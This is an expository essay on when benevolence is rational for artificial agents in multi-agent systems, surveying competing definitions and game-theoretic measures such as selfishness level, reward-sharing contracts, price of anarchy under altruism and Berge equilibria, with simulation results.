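# When It Is Rational for an Agent to Be Benevolent Toward Other Agents

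## What benevolence is and how an agent's goals are described

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that pursues goals by choosing its own actions. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in the same environment, often for different owners. These agents can often help each other by passing on information, taking over a task or clearing an obstacle, though this uses some of their own time or resources. An agent acts benevolently when it voluntarily advances another agent's goals without receiving anything immediately in return. Philosophers and biologists have long asked why anyone should act that way. For artificial agents, there is also the question of what goals to give them, which someone has to decide before they run.

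Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, give two contrasting cases. A business agent negotiating for the best contract it can get has no reason to help its competitors and will refuse. A search agent might take the trouble to update a search engine's results, which over time could reduce internet traffic and so benefit all its users.

The difference is partly due to conflict. Only one bidder gets the contract, so helping a rival's bid hurts the business agent's own, while the search agent loses nothing when a stranger finds an answer. But the absence of conflict is not yet a reason to help. Updating the results takes effort, and the search agent would benefit just as much from the lighter traffic if other agents did all the updating. Which goals and circumstances would make the effort rational? The answer depends on what "benevolent" means, and multi-agent researchers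 have used the word in several incompatible ways.

### Rival definitions

Some researchers call an agent benevolent if it accepts every request for help. Mohamed and Huhns report that Jennings and Campos describe an agent that takes on every goal it can achieve, first come, first served. In *Cooperation Structures*, d'Inverno, Luck and Wooldridge (1997) supply notation that makes this idea exact, although they reject the idea for most purposes. For any two agents i and j, they write will(i, j) for the set of goals i will adopt on j's behalf, and cap(i) for the set of goals i can achieve alone. Agents adopt only goals they can achieve, so will(i, j) always lies inside cap(i). An agent i accepts every request if will(i, j) = cap(i) for every agent j. They leave the contents of will(i, j) open because what an agent will do for others varies by domain, and they use this freedom to represent autonomy.

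Accepting every request is a poor model of benevolence, though, because the agent carries out mistaken requests as readily as sensible ones. Conte (1999), in *Artificial social intelligence*, discusses software assistants that act for a user, and argues that a useful one has to go beyond what the user explicitly asks and consider goals the task might interfere with, as well as interests that may clash with what the user wants at the moment. Such an assistant would sometimes question an instruction. Conte calls the problem "responsible benevolence", and thinks it is hard, partly because people reorder their preferences as they learn new things.

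Under the other established definition, agents are benevolent toward each other when their goals are identical, or at least do not conflict. This definition goes back to *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985). Their field, then called distributed artificial intelligence, studied how several programs could solve a problem together, and virtually everyone in it assumed that the programs' goals were compatible. The programs would trade data and hypotheses and carry out any task that another requested. Rosenschein and Genesereth named this the "benevolent agent assumption" and then dropped it.

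The assumption had been reasonable enough for the systems people were building. A single design team can split a problem into parts, assign each part to an agent and set every agent's goals. *On being responsible* (David, Sichman and Coelho, 1999) contrasts this arrangement with systems in which agents decide for themselves whether to cooperate. But Rosenschein and Genesereth wanted to cover agents from different owners. They mention an automated secretary that has to arrange a meeting with another person's secretary, and autonomous vehicles from two allied armies, which would have different goals but still some reason to cooperate. Even enemy vehicles might both gain by avoiding a fight for a while. They added that robots building one space station, with a shared goal, would have small conflicts over fuel or drifting objects.

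In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, Rosenschein confirms that he and his colleagues coined "benevolent agents" for the components of earlier systems, whose common interest other researchers had assumed without examining it. The term covered both of the later definitions at once, with compatible goals as the background and accepting requests as the behaviour. Durfee, Lesser and Corkill thought the label was wrong. They objected that an agent working toward a goal it shares is selfish, because it acts only to further its own interpretation of that goal. They have a point, since if two robots both want the same space station built, neither gives up anything it cares about by handing the other a tool.

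Mohamed and Huhns define benevolence by four conditions. A benevolent agent helps voluntarily, without a command. It intends its help to benefit its society. It expects no immediate reward. It helps while pursuing a goal of its own, and the help neither prevents nor advances that goal. Their recurring example is a mattress lying in the road. A driver who stops to drag it away loses more time than one who steers around it, but everyone behind gets through faster. Similarly, a software agent might remove locks that a crashed process has left on a database.

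An agent can help without affecting its own goal only if that goal has some slack, because helping takes time. A driver who is out to get to know the town has time to drag the mattress away. A driver rushing a passenger with a heart attack to hospital has none, and Mohamed and Huhns say that this driver should not stop. An agent that wants the best possible deal or the shortest possible journey never has slack, because any money or time it gives up sets back its goal. Such an agent could hardly ever be benevolent in their sense. Requiring that the agent's own goal be unaffected also settles part of the question in advance, since an agent that wrecked its own plans to help a stranger would not count as benevolent and so could not be an example of irrational benevolence. The looser definition (another's goals, voluntary, no immediate payment) leaves open whether helping is wise.

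### Adopting another agent's goal

The definitions so far leave the helper's reasons vague. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist whose work recurs throughout this literature, explained them in terms of goal adoption, which means taking on another agent's goal as one's own. Mohamed and Huhns summarise his three types. Adoption is terminal when the agent has no personal advantage in mind and the goal serves none of its other goals. It is instrumental when the agent adopts the goal as a means to something it wants, and cooperative when the agent adopts the goal because both parties share it. Castelfranchi reserved the word "benevolent" for terminal adoption.

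A farmer feeding chickens is an example of instrumental adoption. Feeding helps the chickens grow, which is their goal, and gives the farmer more to eat. The farmer has adopted one of the chickens' goals without any concern for their other goals, so an agent's helpfulness does not by itself show good intentions.

The search agent could fall under any of the three headings. It might publish its results because it wants other users to find answers, because a less crowded network speeds up its own searches, or because it and the other agents are jointly keeping an index up to date. An observer who saw only the published results could not tell which motive it had. The motive does not matter for some purposes, and Troquard starts from a textbook definition of helping as benefiting another person, whatever the helper's motive. But predicting what an agent will do next requires knowing its motive.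 If the network became so fast that extra traffic made no difference, the instrumental helper would stop publishing and the terminal helper would continue.

An agent can also help others without adopting their goals. Castelfranchi (2011) distinguishes goals that an agent holds internally from functions that its behaviour merely serves, and calls behaviour that only serves a function "goal-oriented" but not "goal-directed". For example, a search agent may store old answers for its own use in a place where other agents happen to read them. This benefits the other agents, but it is not benevolent because the search agent has not adopted any of their goals.

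Castelfranchi's scheme poses a problem for Mohamed and Huhns's definition of benevolence. Following later work by Conte and Castelfranchi, they say that an agent expecting an immediate reward is instrumental and so not benevolent. Yet the main reason they give for helping is that the helper gains in the long run, and an agent that helps for a delayed gain is still using the other's goal as a means. Their definition therefore distinguishes benevolence from investment only by whether the expected reward is immediate. That seems acceptable as a convention, and the definition of a benevolent act used here follows it, but it means many benevolent acts will have instrumental motives.

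### Payoffs, utility and a single helping act

To ask when help is worth its cost, one needs amounts. An agent's payoff is what the agent itself gets from an outcome, such as money, time saved or tasks completed. Its utility is what its choices aim to maximise. Many writers, Rosenschein and Genesereth among them, use the two words for the same thing, which is harmless until an agent cares about somebody else. Then they come apart. In the simplest case, with two agents,

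utility = own payoff + w × the other's payoff,

where the weight w says how much the agent values one unit of the other's payoff against one unit of its own. An agent with w = 0 is selfish, one with w = 1 is impartial, and one with w below 0 is spiteful, in that it will pay to see the other lose. An agent's goal structure is the way its utility depends on its own payoff and on others' payoffs, together with whether its wants have a limit. The driver with an hour to spare and the driver who minimises travel time have different goal structures even if both are perfectly selfish.

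David and colleagues object to describing benevolence in terms of utility. They criticise Jennings and Campos's principle that a member of a responsible society may perform an action if its joint benefit exceeds its joint loss. They argue that utilities take a lot of computation and leave out the goals that move an agent to act. In a large society such as the internet, an agent can more easily find an action that fulfils many other agents' goals than one that maximises their utility. They therefore propose rules based on goals. Under one rule, an agent may adopt another agent's goal if it knows its own action will lead to that goal. The objection about computation is fair, but such a rule does not determine whether a particular favour is worth what the agent gives up to do it, which is hard to judge without comparing amounts of benefit and loss.

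Suppose, then, that one helpful act costs the helper c = 1 and gives the other agent b = 3. Two agents, A and B, each decide once whether to help the other, without knowing what the other will do and without any means of making a binding promise. If both help, each pays 1 and receives 3, and ends with 2. If only A helps, A is down 1 and B is up 3. The four outcomes are these:

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Social welfare |
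|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only A helps | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only B helps | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Social welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. It rises by 2 with every act of help, since the recipient gains 3 and the helper loses 1.

Suppose A is selfish. If B helps, A gets 2 by helping and 3 by not helping. If B does not help, A gets −1 by helping and 0 by not helping. Either way, A does better by 1 if it does not help, and the same holds for B. So two selfish agents both refuse to help and get 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had helped. A game with this structure is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium is the outcome in which neither helps. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual help is not an equilibrium because each agent could then move from 2 to 3 by free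 riding, which means benefiting from the other's help without helping in return.

If both agents have w = 1 and the payoffs stay the same, each agent's utility is given by the last column of the table. When B helps, A's utility is 4 if A helps and 2 if A does not. When B does not help, A's utility is 2 if A helps and 0 if A does not. Helping maximises A's utility in both cases, so it is rational by the standard of rational choice theory. The agents therefore no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma, although their payoffs still form one.

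The business agent's case does not fit this table. If a contract is worth the same to both bidders, the helper loses as much by handing it over as the rival gains, so b is no greater than c and social welfare does not rise. Even an impartial agent would have no reason to hand it over unless it preferred the rival on other grounds.

### The dispute over autonomy and rationality

Castelfranchi did not want "universally and genetically benevolent agents" because, as Mohamed and Huhns quote him, "they are neither autonomous nor rational". *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) treats autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from its environment or from other agents. It also distinguishes executive autonomy, roughly the freedom to choose how to pursue a goal, from motivational autonomy, the freedom to choose which goals to have. A program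 that adopts whatever goals others give it could have plenty of executive autonomy but no motivational autonomy.

Mark d'Inverno and Michael Luck went further in *Understanding Autonomous Interaction*, where they hold that a truly autonomous agent behaves only selfishly and that benevolence "has no place in modelling autonomous agents". In *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, Luck and d'Inverno (1998) contrast objects with autonomous agents using the example of an office shared by two people, Anne and Bill. Anne can simply use a cup on the desk to hold her tea, but when she needs help to move a table she has to persuade Bill, who may refuse and will agree only if there is some motivational benefit in it for him. d'Inverno and Luck (2012) still held much the same view. They wrote that interaction among agents designed to be benevolent is straightforward, but that such systems are limited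 and the real value lies in agents that can decline to cooperate.

Mohamed and Huhns reply that their benevolent agents are fully autonomous. Nobody tells the driver to move the mattress or punishes a driver who goes past. This is a good answer to critics who define benevolence as obeying every request, but it relies on a different definition. Both claims can be true, because an agent that cannot refuse lacks autonomy while one that helps unasked may have it. Castelfranchi's own wording allows for this, since agents that help selectively, for reasons they can weigh, are not "universally" benevolent.

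The claim that autonomous agents are always selfish does not depend on requests. d'Inverno and Luck say that an agent adopts any goal, even one that people would ordinarily call altruistic, to satisfy a "selfish" motivation. Luck and d'Inverno define a motivation as any desire or preference that can lead the agent to generate or adopt goals. For example, greed might produce the goal of robbing a bank. The agent picks the goals that best satisfy its motivations. This definition allows for a desire that other agents do well. An agent with that desire could give up 1 so that a stranger gains 3, get nothing back, and still count as selfish.

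In the terms defined above, they have shown that an autonomous agent maximises its utility, and they call this selfishness. This does not imply that w = 0.

They also claim that an agent cannot be truly autonomous if its goals come from outside. An artificial agent can meet this condition even though it has a designer, because Luck and d'Inverno treat motivations as innate and locate autonomy in the agent's ability to generate goals from them. By that standard, a designer who installs a motivation to help takes away no more autonomy than one who installs hunger or curiosity.

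The argument about rationality depends less on definitions. Castelfranchi, Miceli and Conte objected that benevolent agents waste resources on others and get nothing in return. Mohamed and Huhns answer partly with their condition that help must not block the helper's own goal. The condition removes the charge of waste for an agent whose wants have a limit, since time beyond the deadline was worth nothing to it. But it shows only that helping does the helper no harm, and an agent with time to spare may be equally content to do nothing.

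Mohamed and Huhns's positive argument for benevolence appeals to the welfare of the society. If the society is doing well, they write, then all its members "must be doing well too", and help may also encourage others to help. The inference about members is wrong as stated, because when only A helps, social welfare rises from 0 to 2 while A's own welfare falls from 0 to −1. The suggestion about encouragement is better, but it depends on how other agents respond, so it will be true only in some populations. Mohamed and Huhns concede that benevolence may not suit systems in which agents compete for the same thing, such as money or power.

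Some of this disagreement persists because "rational" can apply to an act, a disposition or a choice of goals. Whether an act is rational depends on the agent's utility and the act's consequences. In the one-off game above, helping is therefore irrational for a selfish agent and rational for an impartial one, regardless of any further facts about autonomy or goodness.

A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way. *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process* defines benevolence as "an a priori disposition to be helpful" and maintains that a theory of cooperation cannot require agents to have one. A selfish agent might still benefit from a helpful disposition if other agents can recognise a helper and treat it better, even though each helpful act, taken alone, leaves it worse off. Artificial intelligence researchers had begun to look beyond single acts by 1986, when *Cooperation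 Without Communication* extended the notion of rationality from individual actions to the decision procedures that produce them.

Whoever builds or owns an agent has to judge whether its goals are well chosen. Mohamed and Huhns expect agents to represent their owners on the web, and to need their owners' preferences and traits, including benevolence, to do it well. An agent can be perfectly rational in pursuing badly chosen goals. For example, if the owner of a business agent has it put a large enough weight on a competitor's payoff, say w = 2, the agent will hand over a contract worth the same to both firms, and its owner will lose the sale.

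## Giving weight to other agents' payoffs

In the one-off helping game an impartial agent helps and a selfish one refuses, so helping must become rational at some weight between w = 0 and w = 1. Helping costs the agent c and adds w × b to its utility through the other's gain, so it is rational when

w × b > c.

With c = 1 and b = 3, helping is rational only if w exceeds 1/3. The other agent's choice doesn't affect this, because B's help adds 3 to A's payoff whether or not A helps B. An agent with w = 0.4 will therefore help a partner it knows to be selfish. Its payoff is −1, but its utility is −1 + 0.4 × 3 = 0.2, compared with 0 if it refuses. The rule doesn't protect against exploitation, since an agent that gives enough weight to the other's gain will prefer to help even when it gets nothing back.

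When one act benefits several agents, the benefits add up. Suppose the search agent spends 1 unit of effort on publishing an answer that saves 0.01 units for each of 1,000 users. The total benefit is 10, so a weight above 0.1 on each user is enough. The business agent, for which b is no greater than c, would need a weight above 1 to hand over its contract. (With a negative weight, which can make sense between rivals, it would never help at a cost.)

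### How much concern a game requires

The rule covers a single act with fixed effects. In many games the cost and benefit of an agent's choice depend on what the others are doing, and then it is less obvious how much concern is enough. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, answer this by adding a share α of social welfare to each agent's payoff:

utility = own payoff + α × social welfare.

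They define the selfishness level of a game as the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible social welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium. (They count only equilibria in which agents do not randomise.)

One calculates the selfishness level by starting from a social optimum and listing every way one agent could gain by deviating alone. If a deviation gains the agent g and lowers social welfare by L, the agent will resist it as long as α × L is at least g, so α must be at least g/L. Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the deviation's appeal factor, and they prove that the selfishness level equals the largest appeal factor. If a game has several social optima, they find the largest appeal factor for each and take the smallest of these. They exclude any optimum from which an agent could gain by moving to another optimum, because no α can deter a move that doesn't lower social welfare.

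In the helping game, social welfare is highest, at 4, when both agents help. If A stops helping, A gains 1 and social welfare falls by 2, so the selfishness level is 1/2. This is equivalent to the weight of 1/3 found above. Social welfare includes A's own payoff, so A now counts its own payoff at 1.5 and B's at 0.5, a ratio of 1/3. In general, a selfishness level of α corresponds to a weight of w = α/(1 + α).

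Apt and Schäfer also work out how the level changes with the number of agents. In their n-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each helper pays c once and gives b to every one of the other n − 1 agents. The selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). In the public goods game, each agent decides how much of its budget to put into a common pot, and an organiser multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all n agents. The level is then (1 − m/n)/(m − 1), or zero if m is at least n. With c = 1, b = 3 and m = 1.5, the two games start from the same point and then move apart:

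| Number of agents | Prisoner's Dilemma: level | Equivalent w | Public goods: level | Equivalent w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.97 | 0.66 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent who cooperates in a larger group gives up the same amount but benefits more agents. In the public goods game, contributions are multiplied by 1.5 whatever the group's size and then divided among its members, so a contributor gets back less of each unit as the group grows. Apt and Schäfer note that experimental economists have observed that people also free ride more in larger groups and less when the multiplier is higher.

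A large population can make benevolence either easier or harder to justify. Any number of agents can read a published answer without using it up, so the search agent needs very little concern for each of them if many will read it. It needs much more concern for each if the only benefit is a fixed amount of freed bandwidth that the other agents must divide.

### Sharing rewards by agreement

Apt and Schäfer do not specify where the extra utility comes from. A designer could build it into the agents, though whether an owner should want that is a separate question. In *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) create the same incentive among selfish agents through a contract under which each agent keeps a share s of its earnings and splits the rest equally among the others.

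In the two-agent game, helping now reduces A's reward by only s × 1, because A would have kept only that share of the 1 it gives up. A also receives a share (1 − s) of the 3 that B gains. Helping is therefore rational as long as 3(1 − s) exceeds s, or s is below 3/4. Willis and colleagues call this limit the self-interest level of the game, the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep while cooperation stays rational. An agent that keeps 3/4 of its own reward and receives 1/4 of its partner's cares about the partner's reward one third as much as its own. A weight of 1/3, a selfishness level of 1/2 and a kept share of 3/4 therefore describe the same incentive.

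The contract only redistributes rewards, so two selfish agents can sign it and each get 2 instead of 0.

For n agents whose help is worth b in total, spread evenly over the others, the kept share is b/(b + c(n − 1)). With the usual numbers, this is 3/5 for three agents and 1/4 for ten. In both cases, the weight that each agent places on any one other agent, relative to itself, is 1/3. The kept share is smaller in a group of ten because each agent gives this weight to nine others, instead of to one as in a pair.

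Equal splitting can also be wasteful. Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each can help only one neighbour. An agent that shares its reward with everybody gives most of it to agents whose choices never affect its own payoff. If it shares only with the neighbour that helps it, it can keep 3/4 of its reward, however large the ring is. Willis and colleagues give a linear program that finds the arrangement that transfers the least reward for any such game, although the computing time roughly triples with each added agent.

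They also set a stricter standard than Apt and Schäfer, who require only that one good outcome be an equilibrium. They require cooperation to be each agent's best choice whatever the others do. The difference doesn't matter in the helping game, but it does in the Stag Hunt, where two agents get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and its partner gets 3. Mutual cooperation is already a Nash equilibrium, so the selfishness level is zero. But an agent that expects its partner to defect will still defect unless a contract sets s at or below 2/3. The stricter standard seems better for agents that have just met and cannot be sure what to expect of each other.

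The contract needs a reward that every agent values equally and a way to make the agreement binding. Even then, an agent may refuse to sign. In the game of Chicken, an agent that is confident its opponent will give way can get a payoff of 4 by standing firm, so it has no reason to accept a contract that gives it 3.

### Measuring the level in learned behaviour

All of these calculations start from a table of payoffs, which nobody has for most environments in which artificial agents learn to act. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the self-interest level by experiment instead. They train each agent separately by reinforcement learning in Markov games, where agents act over many steps and their actions change a shared environment.

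Training begins with one selfish agent in the environment and adds others until the group is complete. The researchers then introduce reward sharing and gradually lower the share of its own reward that each agent keeps. At the first stage, an agent values its own reward 20 times as much as another agent's, and at the last stage it values them equally. Each stage lasts 9,000 episodes, and the researchers run the whole procedure five times with different random seeds. They start with selfish agents to make the test harder. If even these agents learn to cooperate, there is probably no selfish equilibrium left for them to get stuck in. The estimate is the largest kept share at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total measured, using a p-value threshold of 0.1.

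In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that regrow faster when more apples remain, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. When agents did not share rewards, groups of up to four did well, but groups of five or more ate everything and then starved. With sharing, the seven agents collected 295 apples on average when they kept 0.33 of their rewards and 540 when they kept 0.29, so Willis and colleagues place the self-interest level between these two values. An agent therefore had to value another agent's apple at more than a third of its own, and two fifths was enough.

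In Clean Up, seven agents can harvest apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. The estimate for this game is between 0.25 and 0.29, which corresponds to a weight of about one half. This estimate is rougher, since the p-value for the rejected share of 0.29 was 0.06. The more common threshold of 0.05 would have given a higher estimate from the same data. After training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full-time, harvested no apples, and was rewarded only through its share of the others' harvest.

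In the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and mushrooms that reward others too. Sharing rewards made the results slightly worse. The environment turned out not to be a dilemma, because cooperation was already in each agent's own interest. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats the kind that rewards everyone equally will benefit later, when the others eat that kind too. Agents that trained in the full group from the start never learned this because the reward came too many steps later, not because they cared too little about each other.

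Concern for other agents' payoffs also does not fix bad coordination. Even after they stopped overharvesting, the seven agents in Commons Harvest collected less in total than a single agent did on its own.

### Games in which no weight below 1 is enough

Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level is infinite for three well-known games, including the tragedy of the commons. Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose what fraction of a resource to use, and every unit of use is worth 1 minus the total use. Social welfare is highest, at 1/4, when total use is 1/2. If each agent takes 1/4, each earns 1/8. If A then takes 0.01 more, A gains 0.0024 and social welfare falls by 0.0001, so the appeal factor is 24. If A takes only 0.001 more, the appeal factor is 249. The ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks, because a small change in total use near the optimum has almost no effect on social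 welfare but still moves payoff from B to A.

Apt and Schäfer correctly conclude that no share of social welfare, however large, will lead the agents to a social optimum. An infinite α corresponds to w = 1, so agents who are less than fully impartial will take too much, by an amount that depends on w. With two agents of equal weight w, total use in equilibrium is 2/(3 + w). Selfish agents then reach 89% of the highest possible welfare, and agents with w = 1/2 reach 98%. With ten agents, the figures are 33% and 92%. Moderate concern therefore removes most of the loss. The selfishness level does not reflect this improvement because it measures only whether the exact optimum is an equilibrium.

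In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The mathematics and the conclusion are nearly the same as for the commons.

In Bertrand competition, two firms set prices for the same product and the cheaper one makes all the sales. Partial concern for the other firm's profit has no effect here. Suppose both firms charge the price that maximises their joint profit and split the market. A firm that gives weight w to its rival's profit values this split at (1 + w)/2 of the joint profit. Cutting its price very slightly would get it almost the whole joint profit, so it will undercut for any w below 1. Its rival does the same in turn, until the price falls to cost and neither makes a profit. The business agent bidding for a contract is in much the same position. It and a rival agent would bid each other down to zero profit even if each valued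 the other's profit at 90% of its own.

In both models, social welfare includes only the firms' profits and leaves out the customers, who benefit from the low prices. Two firms that gave full weight to each other's profits would behave like a cartel, and Willis and colleagues mention collusion between firms as a case where cooperation may harm everyone outside it.

### When concern makes outcomes worse

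In Apt and Schäfer's framework, if some level of concern α is enough to make a social optimum an equilibrium, every larger α is enough too. But a game can have several equilibria, and agents may end up in a bad one. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) examines the worst case using the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For games about payoffs, it is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. The paper's altruism parameter is the weight w in all of the games about costs below.

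Consider two agents that each need a data service. They can choose a cheap service that costs 1 or an expensive one that costs 4, and agents on the same service split its cost. The best outcome is for both to use the cheap one, at a total cost of 1. Suppose that both are currently on the expensive one, and A considers switching:

| A's choice | A pays | B pays | A's cost if w = 0 | A's cost if w = 1/2 |
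|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Switch | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

A selfish agent switches, and B then follows to save money. An agent with w = 1/2 counts half of the extra 2 that B would have to pay, which cancels what it would save by switching, so it has no reason to switch. The same is true of B, so both stay where they are and together pay four times what they need to.

The example is the two-agent case of a construction by Chen and colleagues. They prove that in such cost-sharing games with n agents, the price of anarchy is n/(1 − w). For two agents, this is 2 if they are selfish, 4 at w = 1/2 and 20 at w = 0.9, and it grows without limit as w approaches 1. A fully impartial agent would never be the first to leave the shared service, however overpriced it was, because leaving adds the cost of a second service to the total.

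Their results for other kinds of game vary:

| Kind of game | w = 0 | w = 1/2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing, n agents | n | 2n | no limit |
| Linear congestion | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion, one facility each from a common list | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

In a linear congestion game, agents choose routes or machines that slow down in proportion to the number of users. The price of anarchy is (5 + 4w)/(2 + w), so concern for others again makes the worst case worse, though only mildly. If every agent picks exactly one facility from the same list, the price of anarchy is 4/(3 + w), and concern helps. Caragiannis and colleagues proved both formulas, and Chen and colleagues later extended the first to weaker kinds of equilibrium. The second formula assumes that agents don't choose at random. If they do, the worst case can come arbitrarily close to 2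 at any level of altruism.

In valid utility games, agents choose resources to cover, with diminishing returns to covering more. Suppose agent 1 can cover site X or site Y, and agent 2 can cover X or do nothing. If agent 1 covers X and agent 2 is idle, they cover one site when they could cover two. Even two perfect altruists can get stuck here, because neither can improve the total by moving alone. Agent 1 would only exchange one site for another, and agent 2 would only cover a site that agent 1 already covers.

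These are all worst-case figures, which a single badly arranged game can produce, so they do not imply that altruistic agents usually do worse. Chen and colleagues also show that the guarantee for the best equilibrium improves with altruism. In linear congestion games, the cost of that equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + w) times the minimum. Altruism thus makes good outcomes more stable, but it can also stabilize bad ones by removing the selfish move that would have broken them up. The two agents with the overpriced service would each pay a half instead of 2 if they could agree to switch together, without caring any less about each other.

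### Agents that maximise only each other's payoff

At the extreme, agents give their own payoff no weight and try only to maximise each other's. The solution concept for such agents is the Berge equilibrium, which, unlike a Nash equilibrium, concerns changes in the other agents' choices. *Characterization and Detection of epsilon-Berge Zhukovskii Equilibria* (2014) defines it as a situation in which, for every agent, the others could not raise that agent's payoff by changing their choices.

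In the helping game, mutual help meets this condition, since A gets 2 and any change by B would reduce that to −1. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) confirms that the Prisoner's Dilemma has no other Berge equilibrium, and that the same outcome is a Nash equilibrium for agents who put enough positive weight on each other's payoffs. With c = 1 and b = 3, a weight just over 1/3 is enough, so the agents do not have to give up their own interests.

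Agents can end up worse off by disregarding their own payoffs. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 3 and raises the other agent's by only 1, mutual help is still the Berge equilibrium, and each agent ends with −2. Impartial agents would not help, because the loss is greater than the gain. A three-player example in *Berge equilibria in n-person 2-strategy games* (2019) has a similar result. Two of the players get between 2 and 2.5 each in the Berge equilibria and 4 each in the Nash equilibria, while the third gets 2 either way. Once the third has chosen, the other two cannot affect each other's payoffs, so the Berge condition does not require them to make the choices that would be best for themselves. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if agents may randomise, but *Example of a finite game with no Berge equilibria at all* (2018) constructs a finite game that has no Berge equilibrium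 even then.

Agents of this kind also need to know a lot about each other. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) discusses Berge equilibrium as a model for relations between humans and advanced AI, and lists three requirements. Each party must know the other's utility function well enough to maximise it. Each must believe the other is trying to do the same in return. Each must also be able to detect defection, and defection must affect the defector's reputation. Mossakowski and Grass argue that current AI development meets none of these requirements, because developers cannot directly determine what their systems want, and the systems have no reason to think humans are maximising AI welfare and no means of dealing with humans who defect.

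The requirements about belief and detection seem to matter mainly for parties that still have interests of their own and are deciding whether to take the risk. An agent that cared only about the other's payoff would help whether or not it expected anything back. But it would still need to know what the other wants, and it would lose more from mistakes than other agents would. An agent with w = 1/3 also has to estimate the other's benefit, b, but it gives up 1 only if it believes the other will gain at least 3, so it can overestimate the benefit by a factor of three before the act reduces social welfare. An agent that ignores its own payoff has no such margin, because it will give up any amount for any benefit it believes the other will get.

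## Benefits that come back to the helper

A selfish agent will help only if helping eventually raises its own payoff. The help might improve an environment that the helper keeps using, or other agents might repay the helper. Mohamed and Huhns rely on both possibilities in their case for benevolence, and they simulated the mattress in the road scenario to study the question.

### Clearing the road

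In the simulation, cars enter a road 32 units long, drive to the end and leave. Some drop mattresses on the way. A benevolent car that comes to a mattress spends 10 clock cycles removing it, while a non-benevolent car steers around it in 5. Each car has a random time limit between 32 and 96 cycles. A benevolent car keeps checking whether it can still finish on time, and once it has no time to spare, it steers around mattresses too.

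Mohamed and Huhns ran the simulation for 2,000 cycles at a time, varying one factor at a time. They first compared roads on which every car was benevolent with roads on which none was. The benevolent cars finished their journeys faster on average at every traffic density, although the difference was small on very crowded roads, where cars mostly waited for each other. They were also faster when the chance of a mattress falling was below about 40% per cycle, but there was no significant difference above that. On roads with both kinds of car, the average journey time became much shorter once more than 20% of the cars were benevolent, and changed little after their share passed 50%.

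Removing a mattress takes 5 more cycles than steering around it, and saves 5 cycles for each later car that would have met it. If one such car follows, the group breaks even, and if two follow, it gains 5 cycles. When mattresses fall often, a new one may land after only one car has gone through, in which case the group gains nothing from the removal. Benevolent cars on these roads also run out of spare time and stop helping.

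None of this shows that removing a mattress benefits the car that removes it. Each car drives the road only once, so it never uses the stretch it has cleared. Earlier cars may have cleared the road ahead, but a non-benevolent car would benefit just as much from that and would save 5 cycles at every remaining mattress. Mohamed and Huhns report only averages over all cars, which cannot show this difference. If helpers beyond half the population add almost nothing to the average speed, then when more than half the cars are helping, a car that stops helping hardly slows down itself or any other car.

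A driver who uses the road every day can benefit from removing the mattress. Stopping to remove it takes 5 extra cycles today but saves 5 on every later trip on which it would still have been there, so the driver breaks even after one such trip and gains from the second onward. If other drivers are helpful, a selfish commuter gains less by stopping, because one of them might have removed the mattress anyway. The search agent also keeps using the network it improves, but in the earlier example, publishing an answer took 1 unit of effort and saved each user 0.01, so the agent would recover only a hundredth of its effort.

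An earlier simulation gave more mixed results. In *Benevolent Agents* (Mohamed and Huhns, 1998), agents carry boxes across a grid to a target area, and the benevolent ones move aside any box that blocks their way. In one layout, boxes sealed off the target, so non-benevolent agents delivered nothing, while benevolent agents delivered all 31 boxes in 308 moves. The agent that moved a blocking box benefited at once, which Mohamed and Huhns acknowledge does not fit their definition of benevolence. In a second layout, agents could get around the obstacles, and benevolent agents needed an average of 435 moves over three runs, compared with 577 for non-benevolent agents. In a third, with three agents and 21 boxes, benevolent agents needed more moves than non-benevolent ones (245 compared with 219), possibly because there were so few agents to use the paths they cleared.

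### When one agent's help keeps the environment in good condition

A selfish agent has a reason to maintain a shared environment if the environment gets worse as soon as that agent stops. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a repeated helping game between two agents. The benefit of help is b₁ when the environment is productive and a smaller amount, b₂, when it is degraded. If either agent refuses to help, the environment is degraded in the next round, and it recovers only after a round in which both help.

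Suppose both agents always help. An agent that refuses once saves c, but in the next round it receives b₂ instead of b₁. Let γ be the discount factor, which says how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. Refusing is then unprofitable if

γ × (b₁ − b₂) > c.

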